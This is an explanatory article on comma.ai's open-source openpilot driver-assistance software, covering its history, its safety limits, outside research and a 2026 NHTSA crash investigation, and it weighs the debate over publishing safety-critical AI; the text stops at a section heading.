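# comma.ai's openpilot and the debate over open-sourcing safety-critical AI

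## What openpilot is and how it came to be published

openpilot is driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car while a human supervises. The American company comma.ai develops it and sells the device that runs it, a small computer with cameras that the owner fixes to the windscreen and connects to the car's electronics. The software is free. Anyone can read its code, copy it and change it, and people have done so since comma.ai first published it on 30 November 2016.

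Carmakers normally keep this kind of software secret, so openpilot has become an example in a wider debate about whether to publish artificial intelligence that can hurt people when it fails. Some people think publishing it makes it safer because outsiders can inspect and test it, while others think this makes it more dangerous because outsiders can also remove its safeguards. Both positions depend on exactly what comma.ai has made public, which has changed over the years. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, opened an investigation into comma.ai's system in September 2026.

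In October 2026, comma.ai reported that more than 30,000 cars carried one of its devices and that those cars had driven about 414 million miles. People probably drove some of those miles themselves, since in 2025, when the company claimed over 100 million miles, it put openpilot's share at 56%.

### How openpilot drives a car

Many recent cars come with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, so their steering, throttle and brakes already respond to electronic commands. These commands travel as short messages over the car's internal network, the CAN (controller area network) bus. openpilot sends the same kind of messages as the factory system and adds no motors, so it works only in cars that accept such messages, currently more than 350 models.

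A camera films the road. Owners mount their devices at slightly different angles, so the software first warps each image to a standard viewpoint. The driving model, a neural network, then uses the image to plan a path for the car and estimate where the lane lines, road edges and cars ahead are. The model runs 20 times a second, according to comma.ai's June 2025 release post, *openpilot 0.9.9*.

openpilot must convert the path its model predicts into commands for the car. In the design that comma.ai described in 2021, a planner used the car's radar as well as the camera to compute a smooth motion over the next few seconds that would follow the path and keep a safe distance from the car in front. The planner output a curvature (how sharply to turn) and an acceleration. A control loop running 100 times a second then translated these into messages for the particular make of car, using the car's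 weight, steering ratio and tyre stiffness, some of which the software estimates as it drives. On a left-hand bend, for example, the model predicts a path that curves left, the planner calculates the matching curvature, and the control loop sets the steering motor's force to produce it. The next images show whether the car has turned enough, and the loop corrects any error. Every message passes through a small hand-written layer of safety code before it reaches the car, and this layer blocks commands outside fixed limits.

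openpilot's driving model learned what a bend looks like from recordings of people driving, not from hand-written rules. What it learned is stored as a large set of numbers, called the model weights. According to comma.ai's release post *openpilot 0.11*, the company's first models that learned without reference to lane lines or other hand-coded features date from 2021. For version 0.11, released in March 2026, comma.ai trained the driving model entirely inside a simulator, a neural network that generates video of the road.

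openpilot is a Level 2 system, meaning that it controls steering and speed while the human driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. comma.ai calls this "hands-off, eyes-on". A second camera faces the driver, and another neural network estimates head position and whether the eyes are open, so that the device can warn a driver who has stopped paying attention.

### The comma one and the order of October 2016

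comma.ai did not set out to give its software away. George Hotz, who had unlocked the iPhone at seventeen and later broke the security of the PlayStation 3, founded the company in September 2015 and soon showed a prototype in an Acura. California's Department of Motor Vehicles answered in January 2016 with a cease-and-desist letter. In September Hotz announced the comma one, a $999 kit that he compared to Tesla's Autopilot and promised to ship by the end of the year.

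On 20 October comma.ai published a short defence of the device, which *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016) reprinted in full. The company argued that Honda's Civic already had lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, and that the comma one did both better, so it should be legal wherever Honda's system was. It said that the driver could retake control at once by pressing a pedal or the cancel button, that the commands would stay within the limits Honda used, and that the device would remove none of the driver's responsibilities.

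In its letter a week later, on 27 October, NHTSA called that last assurance insufficient, because some drivers would very likely use the product beyond its intended purpose. The agency "strongly encouraged" Hotz to delay sales "unless and until you can ensure it is safe". The death in May of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot probably influenced the timing, and Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) connected the agency's firmer approach with that death. According to Transport Topics, the agency also reminded Hotz in the letter that the law would treat his company as a manufacturer of motor vehicle equipment.

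The letter came with a special order, a formal demand for information. *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) lists the questions. NHTSA asked how an owner would install and use the device, and on which roads, at what speeds and in what traffic and weather it could operate safely. It separately demanded the testing or analysis behind those answers. It also asked what would happen if someone plugged the kit into an unsupported car, and whether the kit affected compliance with federal safety standards. Two questions were about the rear-view mirror, which the comma one was to replace. The company had until 10 November to reply and faced fines of up to $21,000 for each day after that. Hotz also had to sign the answers under oath, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation*.

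He cancelled the comma one on 28 October. He complained on Twitter that the agency had opened with threats and made "no attempt at a dialog", and said he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

Whether NHTSA forced the cancellation is disputed. The agency had not banned anything, and Electrek noted at the time that it had not outright asked Hotz to stop. The Eno Center for Transportation argued that NHTSA wanted from comma.ai only what it wanted from everyone else in the industry. Tatarevic thought the company could have answered the agency's questions in a day, which seems optimistic for the one about testing, since it required evidence for every condition in which the device was supposedly safe. Still, a company planning to sell the device within weeks ought to have had much of that evidence already. The agency had also warned that it could prohibit sales if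 it found a defect, so the risk to Hotz's business was real.

### The release of 30 November

Five weeks after the order, comma.ai put the code on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software. It also published plans for the neo, a device hobbyists could build themselves. In *Bypasses NHTSA, Releases Self-Driving Technology to the Public*, Tatarevic (2016) listed the parts as a OnePlus 3 smartphone, a circuit board to connect it to the car, a 3D-printed case and some cooling parts, at a total cost of about $700. The software supported two cars, the 2016 Acura ILX and the 2016 Honda Civic Touring. According to the notes, owners of the similar Honda CR-V could find the message that moved the steering by recording traffic on the CAN bus while the factory lane keeping was running.

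Hotz was frank about the regulatory motive. Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016) repeated his argument that NHTSA regulates physical products that are sold, whereas open-source software is "a whole lot more like speech". According to VentureBeat, he also said that nothing in the announcement was for sale and promised to warn NHTSA before that changed. The agency declined to comment, so nobody tested his argument at the time. The argument also fits the code better than it fits the company's later business of selling hardware. By August 2017 comma.ai was selling the panda, an $88 car interface, and it went on to sell a series of complete devices, including the current $999 comma four.

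Comma.ai also had a commercial motive. *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* (Korosec, 2016) quotes Hotz comparing openpilot to Android, which Google gives away to keep people on its network. Each neo would send driving data back to comma.ai, and Hotz reckoned that a hundred of them would form the second-largest such network, after Tesla's. He also expected outside programmers to speed up the work, and within half a day of the release some were discussing how to adapt the code to older Teslas and the Ford Fusion.

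Hotz himself has since withdrawn: he gave up day-to-day leadership in October 2022, and his work at comma.ai ended in November 2025.

### What is public, and since when

In 2016, comma.ai published the code that planned and carried out the car's movements, but it released visiond, the program that interpreted the camera images, only as a compiled file, which people cannot readily read. A comment beneath the report by Hackaday (2016) quotes Hotz as explaining that comma.ai wanted to be "as open as possible without killing the company", and that its business model required visiond to stay closed for the moment. The following summer, he told Fortune (2017) that he planned to make the project "even more open-source than it was".

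openpilot's vision module was not open, which made the system harder for outsiders to check. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) studied how openpilot coped with faulty sensor data. They could run and alter its control software, which had more than 22,000 lines, but they had to build a substitute for the vision module. They used a simple lane-marker detector with a single hidden layer of ten nodes and fed it road images from a public collection. Their experiments therefore tested openpilot's controls but not its vision module.

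comma.ai closed the gap in steps. The project's release notes, *RELEASES.md* (2019), record an open-source version of the camera calibration in August 2018 and then, under version 0.5.8 of 17 January 2019, the entry "Open sourced visiond". They have no separate entry for the model weights. Since visiond was the program that ran the driving model, January 2019 is the most likely date at which outsiders gained ready access to them. Later that year comma.ai was describing the driving model as a named file in the public code.

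| Part of the system | Public? | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, control and car-interface code | Yes | 30 November 2016 |
| Plans for the neo | Yes | 30 November 2016 |
| Vision program (visiond) | Yes; earlier only in compiled form | 17 January 2019 |
| Model weights | Yes | 2019, most likely January |
| comma.ai's test reports on its driving models | Yes | June 2025 |
| Training code for the current driving model | No | – |
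| Driving recordings from users | Samples only | – |

The last two rows show what outsiders can and cannot do. With the weights, a researcher can run the driving model on any video, measure its mistakes, or train it further for a new purpose. But the weights are millions of unannotated numbers, so reading them does not explain why the model steers as it does. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the model from scratch. An outside review, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, found the trained weights in the public repository but not the code that trains the learned simulator, which stays on comma.ai's internal systems. The company has described the method in a research paper.

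comma.ai has likewise released some of its data, including 33 hours of driving on a Californian highway and 100,000 minutes of compressed video. According to the same review, the company trained an early version of its simulator on three million minutes of video, 30 times as much as in the second collection. Devices upload recordings to comma.ai by default, though owners can turn this off, and the company's early terms gave it a permanent right to use them. This is consistent with the plan Hotz described in 2016, in which comma.ai would give away the code and treat the network as its asset.

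### The licence and forks

comma.ai publishes openpilot under the MIT licence, one of the shortest and most permissive in common use. It lets anyone use, change, redistribute and even sell the software, provided that they keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. The weights sit in the same repository and so come under the same general terms, although comma.ai's notice says that some parts carry other licences "as specified". The notice also disclaims any warranty, requires users to indemnify comma.ai against claims arising from their use, and describes openpilot as alpha-quality software for research, "not a product". The company's shop meanwhile offers the comma four to ordinary drivers as something they can plug in and use within 15 minutes.

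Forks such as sunnypilot and FrogPilot are modified copies of openpilot maintained by people outside comma.ai. The MIT licence allows forks without comma.ai's permission and gives the company no right to approve their changes. Good First Issue, a site that lists open-source projects, showed 10,898 forks of openpilot on GitHub around mid-2026. That figure greatly overstates the number of distinct versions on the road, because GitHub counts every personal copy, including those that programmers make only to send comma.ai a correction.

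openpilot's MIT licence does not require the maintainer of a fork to publish its source code. Some other open-source licences, known as copyleft licences, require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms. sunnypilot, a fork of openpilot, kept part of its development closed for a time. In *A New Chapter*, its developers announced that they were opening the project completely and that their original reasons for secrecy no longer applied. A driver who installs a fork may therefore be running software that outsiders can inspect less well than the original, even though all of the original code is public.

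## The case for publishing: inspection, outside testing and a fixed safety layer

Hotz's argument for opening openpilot begins with ownership. In *This Hacker Is Making a Driverless Car in His Garage*, a Reason interview from when openpilot had 99 users, he objected to the suggestion that they were hacking into carmakers' systems, "because it's your car, right?" He explained that an owner who installs openpilot doesn't change the car's own programs and only needs to find out which messages move the steering, throttle and brakes. He doubted that carmakers would object, since openpilot might help them sell cars, but he thought getting permission from their lawyers would take longer than working out the messages.

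This is a reason to let owners take risks with their own property. It does not cover their passengers or people in other cars, who share the risk without choosing it, so comma.ai also needs an argument that publishing makes the software safer.

Part of Hotz's answer to safety critics is that anyone can check openpilot. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *George Hotz*, he complained that people often told him openpilot was unsafe, but none of those he asked had read its safety documents. He also said that openpilot's limit on steering force was far lower than Tesla's. Outsiders could look up openpilot's limit in its code, but they could not do the same for Tesla's.

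He also wanted help. He told Reason that self-driving cars would take "the effort of a lot more than one small startup", and he invited rivals to copy his code for free. Comma.ai was about to pay $10,000 to a user who had just adapted openpilot to the Chevrolet Volt, and it was offering bounties for the Ford Fusion, the Tesla Model S and the BMW i3. Adapting the software to a new car suits volunteers because the work requires the car, and a small company cannot buy one of each. The list of supported cars had grown from two models to 45 by 2019. By 2021 the project had more than 230 contributors and 50,000 lines of code, according to Fontana (2021), a thesis on how the project tests its software.

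Hotz also treated ordinary driving as a form of testing. In 2019 he said that openpilot had about a thousand weekly users and made tens of thousands of mistakes a week. He said these mistakes had "zero consequences" because drivers corrected them, and that each correction showed comma.ai where the software had gone wrong. The mistakes are harmless only if drivers catch every one in time, and comma.ai designed the safety code to make that possible.

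### How the safety code works

On its *Safety* documentation page, comma.ai sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must never change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

The company explained how it enforces them in an undated post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. In the design it describes, the safety code runs on the panda, comma.ai's car interface, which has its own processor. The panda stores a variable called "controls_allowed". When the driver switches on cruise control, the variable becomes true and the panda lets openpilot's commands through to the car. When the driver cancels cruise control or touches the brake, the variable becomes false and the panda stops sending the commands, whatever the rest of openpilot is computing.

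Even while the variable is true, the panda checks each command against fixed limits. If the driving model mistakes a shadow for a sharp bend and openpilot requests violent steering as a result, the panda blocks the request. The car's own limits also apply, because openpilot sends the same kind of messages as the factory system.

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding et al., 2022) lists some of the limits. openpilot could accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² and brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², and the driver could overpower its steering with less than 3 newton metres of extra torque. At the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, that takes a force roughly equal to the weight of a large bottle of water.

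According to comma.ai, its steering limit means that a car takes 0.9 seconds to drift 1 metre sideways, even at maximum steering. At 30 m/s (67 mph), the car travels 27 metres forward in that time. If it is 1.8 metres wide and started in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, it had 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so the wheels on the side it drifted towards would be just over the line. With a constant sideways acceleration, the distance grows with the square of the time, so after 1.8 seconds the car would be about 4 metres to the side, in the next lane.

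Hotz told Reason that a driver who disliked what the car was doing could "just casually reach out and grab it". A driver whose hands are close to the wheel might well do this within a second. But comma.ai advertises openpilot as "hands-off", and a driver whose hands are in their lap takes longer to reach the wheel.

Because these limits sit outside the driving model, comma.ai tells users that they may change the model, the controls, the tuning and even the sensors. The company says openpilot keeps its functional safety, meaning protection against hazards from faulty electronics and software, as long as users leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. It says that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network".

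Probably the best technical argument for publishing openpilot is that a competent programmer can read the safety code and check its limits, even though reading the model's weights does not reveal how the car will steer. comma.ai writes the safety code to MISRA C, a strict set of coding rules common in the car industry, and says it observes the guidelines of ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in cars. It also says it tests each release in simulation, on bench hardware and in a car. These are the company's own statements, and its documentation names no outside body that has certified the system.

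The argument is weaker for driver attention, which comma.ai's post lists as the first principle of its safety model. Driver monitoring relies on a neural network and runs outside the panda. Hotz admitted in 2019 that there were several "pretty obvious" ways to cheat it and said he would not call openpilot finished until he had closed them.

### What the safety code cannot do

The panda can block a harmful command, but it cannot issue a needed command that openpilot fails to send. If a lorry has stopped in the lane and the driving model does not detect it, openpilot sends no command to brake. The messages it does send are all within the panda's limits, so the panda lets them through, and the car hits the lorry unless the driver or another system brakes.

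comma.ai accepts this. In a Level 2 system, its post argues, "doing nothing is always a safe option", and users must never rely on the car to take an action. The panda can be simple because of this rule: it only has to recognise commands that are too strong, and needs no understanding of the road. The price is that doing nothing is safe only while the driver is watching.

The cap on braking protects the car behind from a needless emergency stop, but it also prevents openpilot from braking hard when it needs to. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. From 30 m/s, a car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs 900/7, or about 129 metres, to stop. At 10 m/s², which is near the limit for tyres on a dry road, it needs 45 metres.

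According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report on the US investigation, comma.ai's website warns that openpilot limits its own braking by design and that stationary vehicles in the lane may affect its performance. NHTSA is now investigating crashes involving stationary vehicles. Hotz said in 2019 that openpilot was worse than Tesla's Autopilot at dealing with stopped cars because radar alone could not distinguish a stopped car from a signpost. In the same interview, he said that openpilot still switched off the factory's automatic emergency braking in cars where it controlled the speed, although he planned to change that. Drivers of those cars had therefore lost a system that could have braked when openpilot did not.

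### What outsiders learned from the code

With the source code, outsiders can deliberately introduce faults into openpilot and see how it responds. Rubaiyat and colleagues did this in 2018 with version 0.4.2. They worked out which actions would be dangerous in which situations, such as accelerating when already too close to a slower car, and then programmed faults in the sensor data to begin in those situations. In their simulation, a car starting at 60 mph followed another through five scenarios, with 1,128 runs of each.

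The faults took effect in 3,678 of the 5,640 runs. In 1,316 of these, the car got too close to the one in front, left its lane or stopped for no reason, and in 402 of those openpilot gave no alert. When it did give one, the average warning time was between 2.7 and 6.1 seconds, depending on the scenario, which is longer than the 1.8 seconds the researchers assumed drivers would take to react.

The breakdown by type of fault is more useful than the totals. When the researchers corrupted the path that the vision module passed to the controls, a hazard followed in 539 of 540 cases, which suggests the controls could not detect a bad path. Corrupting only the camera's estimate of the distance to the car in front caused no hazards, because openpilot relied mainly on radar to measure that distance. When they corrupted the radar's estimate as well, 152 of 557 cases ended in a hazard. A test driver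 could hardly have traced the first weakness to the connection between the vision module and the controls. The study's results for rain and snow reveal less about openpilot, because they depend on the researchers' substitute for the vision module.

By 2022 outsiders could run openpilot's real driving model. In *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022) connected openpilot to the driving simulator CARLA, using software that comma.ai provided and adding radar data. They ran it ten times through each of 48 scenarios from the automatic braking test of Euro NCAP, the European safety body. In these scenarios the car in front stands still, moves slowly or brakes. From an identical start, openpilot sometimes avoided the other car and sometimes hit it. A single pass on a test track therefore proves little about such a system, and software that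 anyone can run makes it much easier to repeat a test hundreds of times.

In simulation, openpilot hit a stationary car within 30 metres ahead in almost every case when it was travelling at 4.5 m/s (about 10 mph) or faster. A car braking at openpilot's cap of 3.5 m/s² can stop from 4.5 m/s in 3 metres, so the cap can hardly explain these collisions. openpilot probably braked late or not at all. Weng and colleagues noted that comma.ai does not design openpilot for emergency collision avoidance, and their results agreed with the company's claims when the car ahead kept a steady speed. The simulator may also have made openpilot look worse than it is, because the driving model was trained on video of real roads.

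The attack study by Zhou and colleagues tested the limits most directly. They assumed that an attacker had already got malicious software into the system. The software altered openpilot's commands at dangerous moments but kept them within the limits that the researchers had found in the public code. Of 1,440 simulated drives, 1,201 (83.4%) ended in a hazard, nearly always without an alert. When the timing and length of the attacks were random, 39.8% of drives ended in a hazard.

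That 83.4% is probably too high for a car with an attentive driver. The simulated driver reacted only to openpilot's alerts, commands beyond the limits and speeds well above the cruise setting. It did not monitor the road, so it did nothing when the car steadily closed in on the one in front, whereas a real driver would often have braked. The simulation also left out factory emergency braking and the panda's own checks, so the study does not establish that a real panda would have let every command through.

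The steering result is harder to dismiss because steering attacks led to a hazard after about 1.4 seconds on average, while the simulated driver needed 2.5 seconds to act. In separate runs with commands strong enough for the simulated driver to notice, the driver still prevented none of the steering hazards. By comma.ai's own figure, a car can drift a metre in 0.9 seconds, so it can be in the next lane before a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time touches the wheel. The limits make it possible for a quick driver to recover from a steering fault, but they do not guarantee that an average driver will.

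Zhou and colleagues also found that, without any attack, openpilot touched or crossed lane lines 0.46 times a second, or 23 times in a 50-second drive. They called this a defect that needed fixing. Owners would hardly tolerate that on a real road, so the simulator probably caused some of it.

The three papers are good evidence that outsiders can find and measure weaknesses in published software, but none of them reports that comma.ai fixed those weaknesses.

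### Whether the code helps attackers more

Zhou and colleagues' attack depended on knowing the limits, and they noted that a real attacker could look them up as they had. In 2019, Hotz responded to worries about hacking by saying that people could already take over a car's internal network before comma.ai existed. That is true of the network, but openpilot's code also shows exactly how large a command the panda will accept.

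Still, an attacker needs access to the device or the car to use any of this, and someone with that access could find the limits by trial and error. Publishing them mainly saves the attacker time. It also saves defenders time, and they benefit more than attackers do if comma.ai acts on what they find.

### Who finds the faults

People can learn a lot about a driver-assistance system without its source code. In 2020 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, road-tested several systems and ranked the comma two, an earlier comma device, first. The year before, Hotz had praised the organisation for describing what was wrong with automatic lane changes in Tesla's closed system. Road tests can compare open and closed products on equal terms, but they are less useful for explaining a failure or finding one that happens once in several hundred drives.

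The release post *openpilot 0.10.3* describes openpilot as the joint work of comma.ai and the community, and asks users for feedback and driving data. The company's September 2026 account of its "most entertaining bugs" includes two problems that drivers reported. In 2019 drivers complained that their cars were leaving clearly marked lanes. Staff found that sunlight reflected on bonnets had caused the company's labelling software to mark lane lines that did not exist, and the driving model had learned to detect them in the middle of the lane. In October 2020 drivers complained that openpilot was cutting across the inner line on long bends at night. Staff traced this to headlights shining on continuous lines, which had caused errors in the software that calculated the car's movement for the training data.

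In both cases users noticed the symptom and staff found the cause, which lay in training software that outsiders could not read. Staff had noticed an earlier fault, a slight pull to the right, in 2017 but took months to explain it. A motion sensor's readings became skewed as the device warmed up, which distorted the training data. Most of the bugs in the account concern the training of the driving model, so the account is weak evidence of what volunteers contribute elsewhere, such as to the code for particular cars.

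One of the bugs lay partly in the public code. When a camera's picture is smaller than the driving model expects, openpilot fills in the border, and it must do this exactly as the training software did. comma.ai got this wrong four times because the two programs are separate and both kept changing. Outsiders could read openpilot's code but couldn't check it against the training software, which they couldn't see.

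## The case against publishing: modified versions, crashes and responsibility

Critics of openpilot object that the owner of a comma device can read the warnings and choose the risk, but a family in the next lane has no say. If the software can kill that family, critics argue, somebody should have to show that it is reasonably safe before anyone uses it on a public road. NHTSA took a similar position in its 2016 order, when it demanded the testing behind comma.ai's claims. Landymore (2026), in *We Are Alarmed to Learn That People Are Installing DIY Self-Driving “Mods”*, quotes the writer Cairo Smith, who put it more bluntly: "You do not get mods on the freeway."

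A demand for proof of safety before release would also apply to many systems that carmakers sell. NHTSA does not approve driver assistance before it goes on sale in the US, and carmakers certify their own vehicles. NTSB (2026), the federal board that investigates transport accidents, called in March for standardised performance requirements after studying two fatal crashes from 2024 in which a Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free system, failed to stop for a stationary vehicle. The board concluded that the drivers had relied on the system too much. Ford keeps BlueCruise's code secret, so this kind of failure can happen even when the code is not published.

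Critics therefore need a reason to be stricter with openpilot than with Ford, and the best one is that openpilot's users can change it. Ford can test the version of BlueCruise that its customers use. When an owner replaces openpilot with a fork, the car runs a different program from the one comma.ai tested, and the fork's maintainer may have done much less testing.

comma.ai's reply is that the fixed safety code restrains a fork as firmly as it restrains openpilot, provided the fork's maintainer has left that code alone. This answers the worry that a bad change will jerk the steering wheel, but not the worry that it will make the software worse at noticing a stopped car. All five crashes that NHTSA is now investigating involved a stopped or slow vehicle in the car's own lane.

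### Who answers for a crash

Critics also object that publishing lets a maker avoid responsibility. comma.ai sells the device but gives the software away under a licence that puts the risk on users. In 2016, Hotz argued in his defence that published code resembles speech and that he was selling nothing.

That is a reasonable defence for someone who only publishes code. It is weaker for comma.ai now that the company sells a device whose main purpose is to run the code, and advertises it as "hands free driving for the car you already have". NHTSA has named the hardware and openpilot in its investigation, so the agency has not treated the free software as outside its authority. No court or regulator has yet ruled on the point in this case.

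The licence also protects comma.ai less than it might seem to, because its terms can bind only people who accepted them. A passenger or the driver of another car, who did not accept them, can sue the openpilot user and might try to sue comma.ai or the maintainer of a fork. The indemnity clause would then let comma.ai recover its losses from the user, but few users could pay the damages for a death.

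The harder problem for an injured person is proving whose software was at fault. 汽车商业评论 (2026), a Chinese car-industry magazine, suggests in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* that responsibility might fall on a fork's maintainer if the fault lay in a function they had added, and on comma.ai if it lay in a driving model, planner or safety module the fork had kept. The car's factory system may also have been controlling the speed, because on some models openpilot only steers, while the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead and brakes. An investigator must therefore establish which program was installed and which system was controlling the brakes.

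### What comma.ai requires of forks

comma.ai sets conditions for forks on its *Safety* page. Maintainers must not disable or "nerf" (weaken) driver monitoring or the checks on excessive commands. If they change anything in the safety code, they may not use the openpilot trademark. They must also keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for whatever they changed, and make sure that every test passes. comma.ai bans those who break the rules from its servers, along with their users.

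The tests are the most useful part of this because they let a programmer check what would otherwise be a promise. However, they cover only the safety code, and driver monitoring runs outside it, so a fork could pass every test and still let its driver sleep. The rules also do not require maintainers to publish their changes. During the years when sunnypilot's developers kept its safety code closed, outsiders had to take their word for what it did.

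A ban cuts off a fork's users from the services that comma.ai runs on its servers, such as online storage of their drives. This gives the maintainer of a popular fork a reason to comply. But openpilot runs on a device in the car, so a banned car can still steer itself. comma.ai also cannot withdraw the code, because the MIT licence lets people keep copying and changing it. apilot, a fork listed as unsafe, is still available to download.

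Bans probably also make it harder for comma.ai to monitor the cars it has most reason to worry about, because a banned device can no longer send the company its recordings.

comma.ai has a stronger option that it has chosen not to use. It could publish every line of openpilot and still sell a device that accepts only comma.ai's own software. Instead it lets owners install what they like, and two identical comma fours may be running quite different programs. Much of the danger that critics attribute to publishing comes from this separate decision about the hardware. A locked device would not stop determined hobbyists, who could build their own as they did with the neo, but it would stop an ordinary customer from switching to a fork in a few minutes. It would also end much of the outside experimentation that comma.ai values. 汽车商业评论 expects the company to face this choice whatever NHTSA decides.

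### The federal investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation, Preliminary Evaluation PE26007, on 21 September 2026. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation, and opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. The investigation covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 devices (the comma three, comma 3X and comma four).

*NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes the agency's case. Two of the five crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured eleven others, some seriously. NHTSA learned of the crashes from mandatory company reports, a consumer complaint and contact with police. Its early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

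It is still unclear how many of the five crashes happened while openpilot was driving. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* reports that the system was "powered on or engaged" in all five, but according to Lambert, NHTSA has confirmed this only for "multiple crashes". "Powered on" is also weak evidence that openpilot was driving, since a comma device can be on while the human does all the driving.

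NHTSA intends to examine both openpilot's performance and its safeguards. It also wants to know whether drivers were running forks, as Castillo (2026) reported in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*. Lambert noted that the agency drew heavily on comma.ai's advertising, including the claim that openpilot "can drive for hours without intervention". That may well be true on an easy road, but it also leads customers to expect hours with nothing to do, and a person in that position is likely to stop paying attention.

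Neither comma.ai nor Hotz had answered requests for comment when the investigation became public, according to IT之家. NHTSA can close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The ten newest cases on NHTSA's list, opened between 23 October and 19 November, include no such upgrade. The list would not show a closure, but the investigation is probably still in its first stage.

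A recall would be awkward. comma.ai could send corrected software to everyone running openpilot, but each fork's maintainer would have to adopt the correction separately, and some might not.

### Louisiana, Missouri and Utah

Lambert found four of the five crashes in NHTSA's public data, and details of three have come out.

In the Louisiana crash, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 with a comma device hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a highway in Ascension Parish in February 2026. Louisiana State Police's *Two Killed in Ascension Parish Crash on Interstate 10* (2026) almost certainly describes the same event. Shortly before 8:30 p.m. on 1 February, a 2022 RAV4 ran into the back of an empty, fully marked police car, which was standing in the left lane with its emergency lights on while officers dealt with an earlier crash. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. Journalists matched the two records,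 which agree on the model, month, parish and type of vehicle hit.

comma.ai told NHTSA that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. IT之家 identifies it as FrogPilot. comma.ai has an obvious interest in that answer, although it gave it in a report to a federal agency. It is not known whether FrogPilot was engaged at the time, what its maintainer had changed in that version, or whether the driver was watching the road.

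A fork can replace the driving model, change how the car controls its speed or weaken driver monitoring, and any of these could have mattered here. But a fork can also leave comma.ai's driving model unchanged, in which case official openpilot might have missed the same police car. If the device saved its video, investigators could run both versions on that video and compare the results. This would be easier than with a carmaker's system because openpilot's code and weights are public.

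In Missouri in September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead on a highway at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries. According to Honda's account, cited by 汽车商业评论 and based on a police report and legal papers, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep. It is unclear from this account whether the device was running openpilot or a fork, and whether it was steering.

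Of the three crashes, this is the one where a modification could most easily have made the difference. A fork with driver monitoring switched off would explain why the car continued at 80 mph with nobody awake. If the device was running unmodified openpilot, comma.ai would need to explain whether the camera detected that the driver's eyes had closed, what warnings followed, and what the device did when the driver ignored them.

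How openpilot could have responded depends on the car. Where it controls the speed, it can slow the car when a driver stops responding. Where it only steers, it can sound an alarm or stop steering, but to stop steering at 80 mph with the driver asleep may be worse than doing nothing. If Honda's own cruise control was holding the speed, it also failed to brake.

The Utah crash is the least complicated case. In July 2026 a 2021 Toyota Corolla with openpilot hit a stationary saloon near Mona at about 56 mph. Reports mention neither a fork nor a sleeping driver. That does not rule out a modification, and investigators must still establish whether openpilot was engaged and whether it or Toyota's system controlled the speed. But if the car was running official openpilot and openpilot controlled the brakes, the crash cannot be blamed on a fork.

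Much less is known about the other two. IT之家 could not identify the second fatal crash from the report numbers NHTSA gave. Lambert found only one fatal crash among the four crashes in the public data, so the other is presumably the fifth crash, whose report the agency has not released. Without that report, nobody outside the investigation can say whether forks were involved in both fatal crashes or only one.

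### Whether openpilot could have stopped in time

The limit on openpilot's braking matters at these speeds. Zhou and colleagues found a cap of 3.5 m/s² in the public code in 2022. comma.ai's *Safety* page gives no braking figure and refers instead to ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, so the cap may have changed since. If it is still 3.5 m/s², the stopping distance v²/2a gives these results for a stationary obstacle:

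| Speed | Distance to stop at 3.5 m/s² | Distance to stop at 10 m/s² | Latest time to begin braking at 3.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 mph (25.0 m/s) | 90 m | 31 m | 3.6 s from the obstacle |
| 82 mph (36.7 m/s) | 192 m | 67 m | 5.2 s from the obstacle |

At 192 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide looks about as wide as the full moon. The driving model would have to immediately recognise something that small as a stopped vehicle in its own lane.

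The cap also leaves the driver very little time to step in. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 10 m/s² needs 122 metres to stop from 82 mph. openpilot should have begun braking by the time the car is within 192 metres of the obstacle, so the driver has 70 metres, or about 1.9 seconds, to realise that it has not. From 56 mph the driver needs 69 metres to stop and has only about 0.8 seconds to realise it. A driver who waits any longer can no longer stop in time and will have to steer around the obstacle. An attentive driver would do better not to wait, but people who have watched a system brake correctly hundreds of times tend to wait a moment to see if it will.

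The figures for 82 mph may not apply to the Missouri crash, because the vehicle ahead could have been moving. If that vehicle was travelling at a steady 50 mph, the Accord needed to slow by only 32 mph and could have done so within a gap of about 29 metres.

The cap may not have mattered in that crash. If the Accord really was doing 82 mph when it hit the other vehicle, it had not slowed from its cruise setting of 80, so neither openpilot nor Honda's system had begun to brake, and a higher cap would not have helped. That would fit the late or missing braking in Weng and colleagues' simulator tests.

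### Three deaths in 414 million miles

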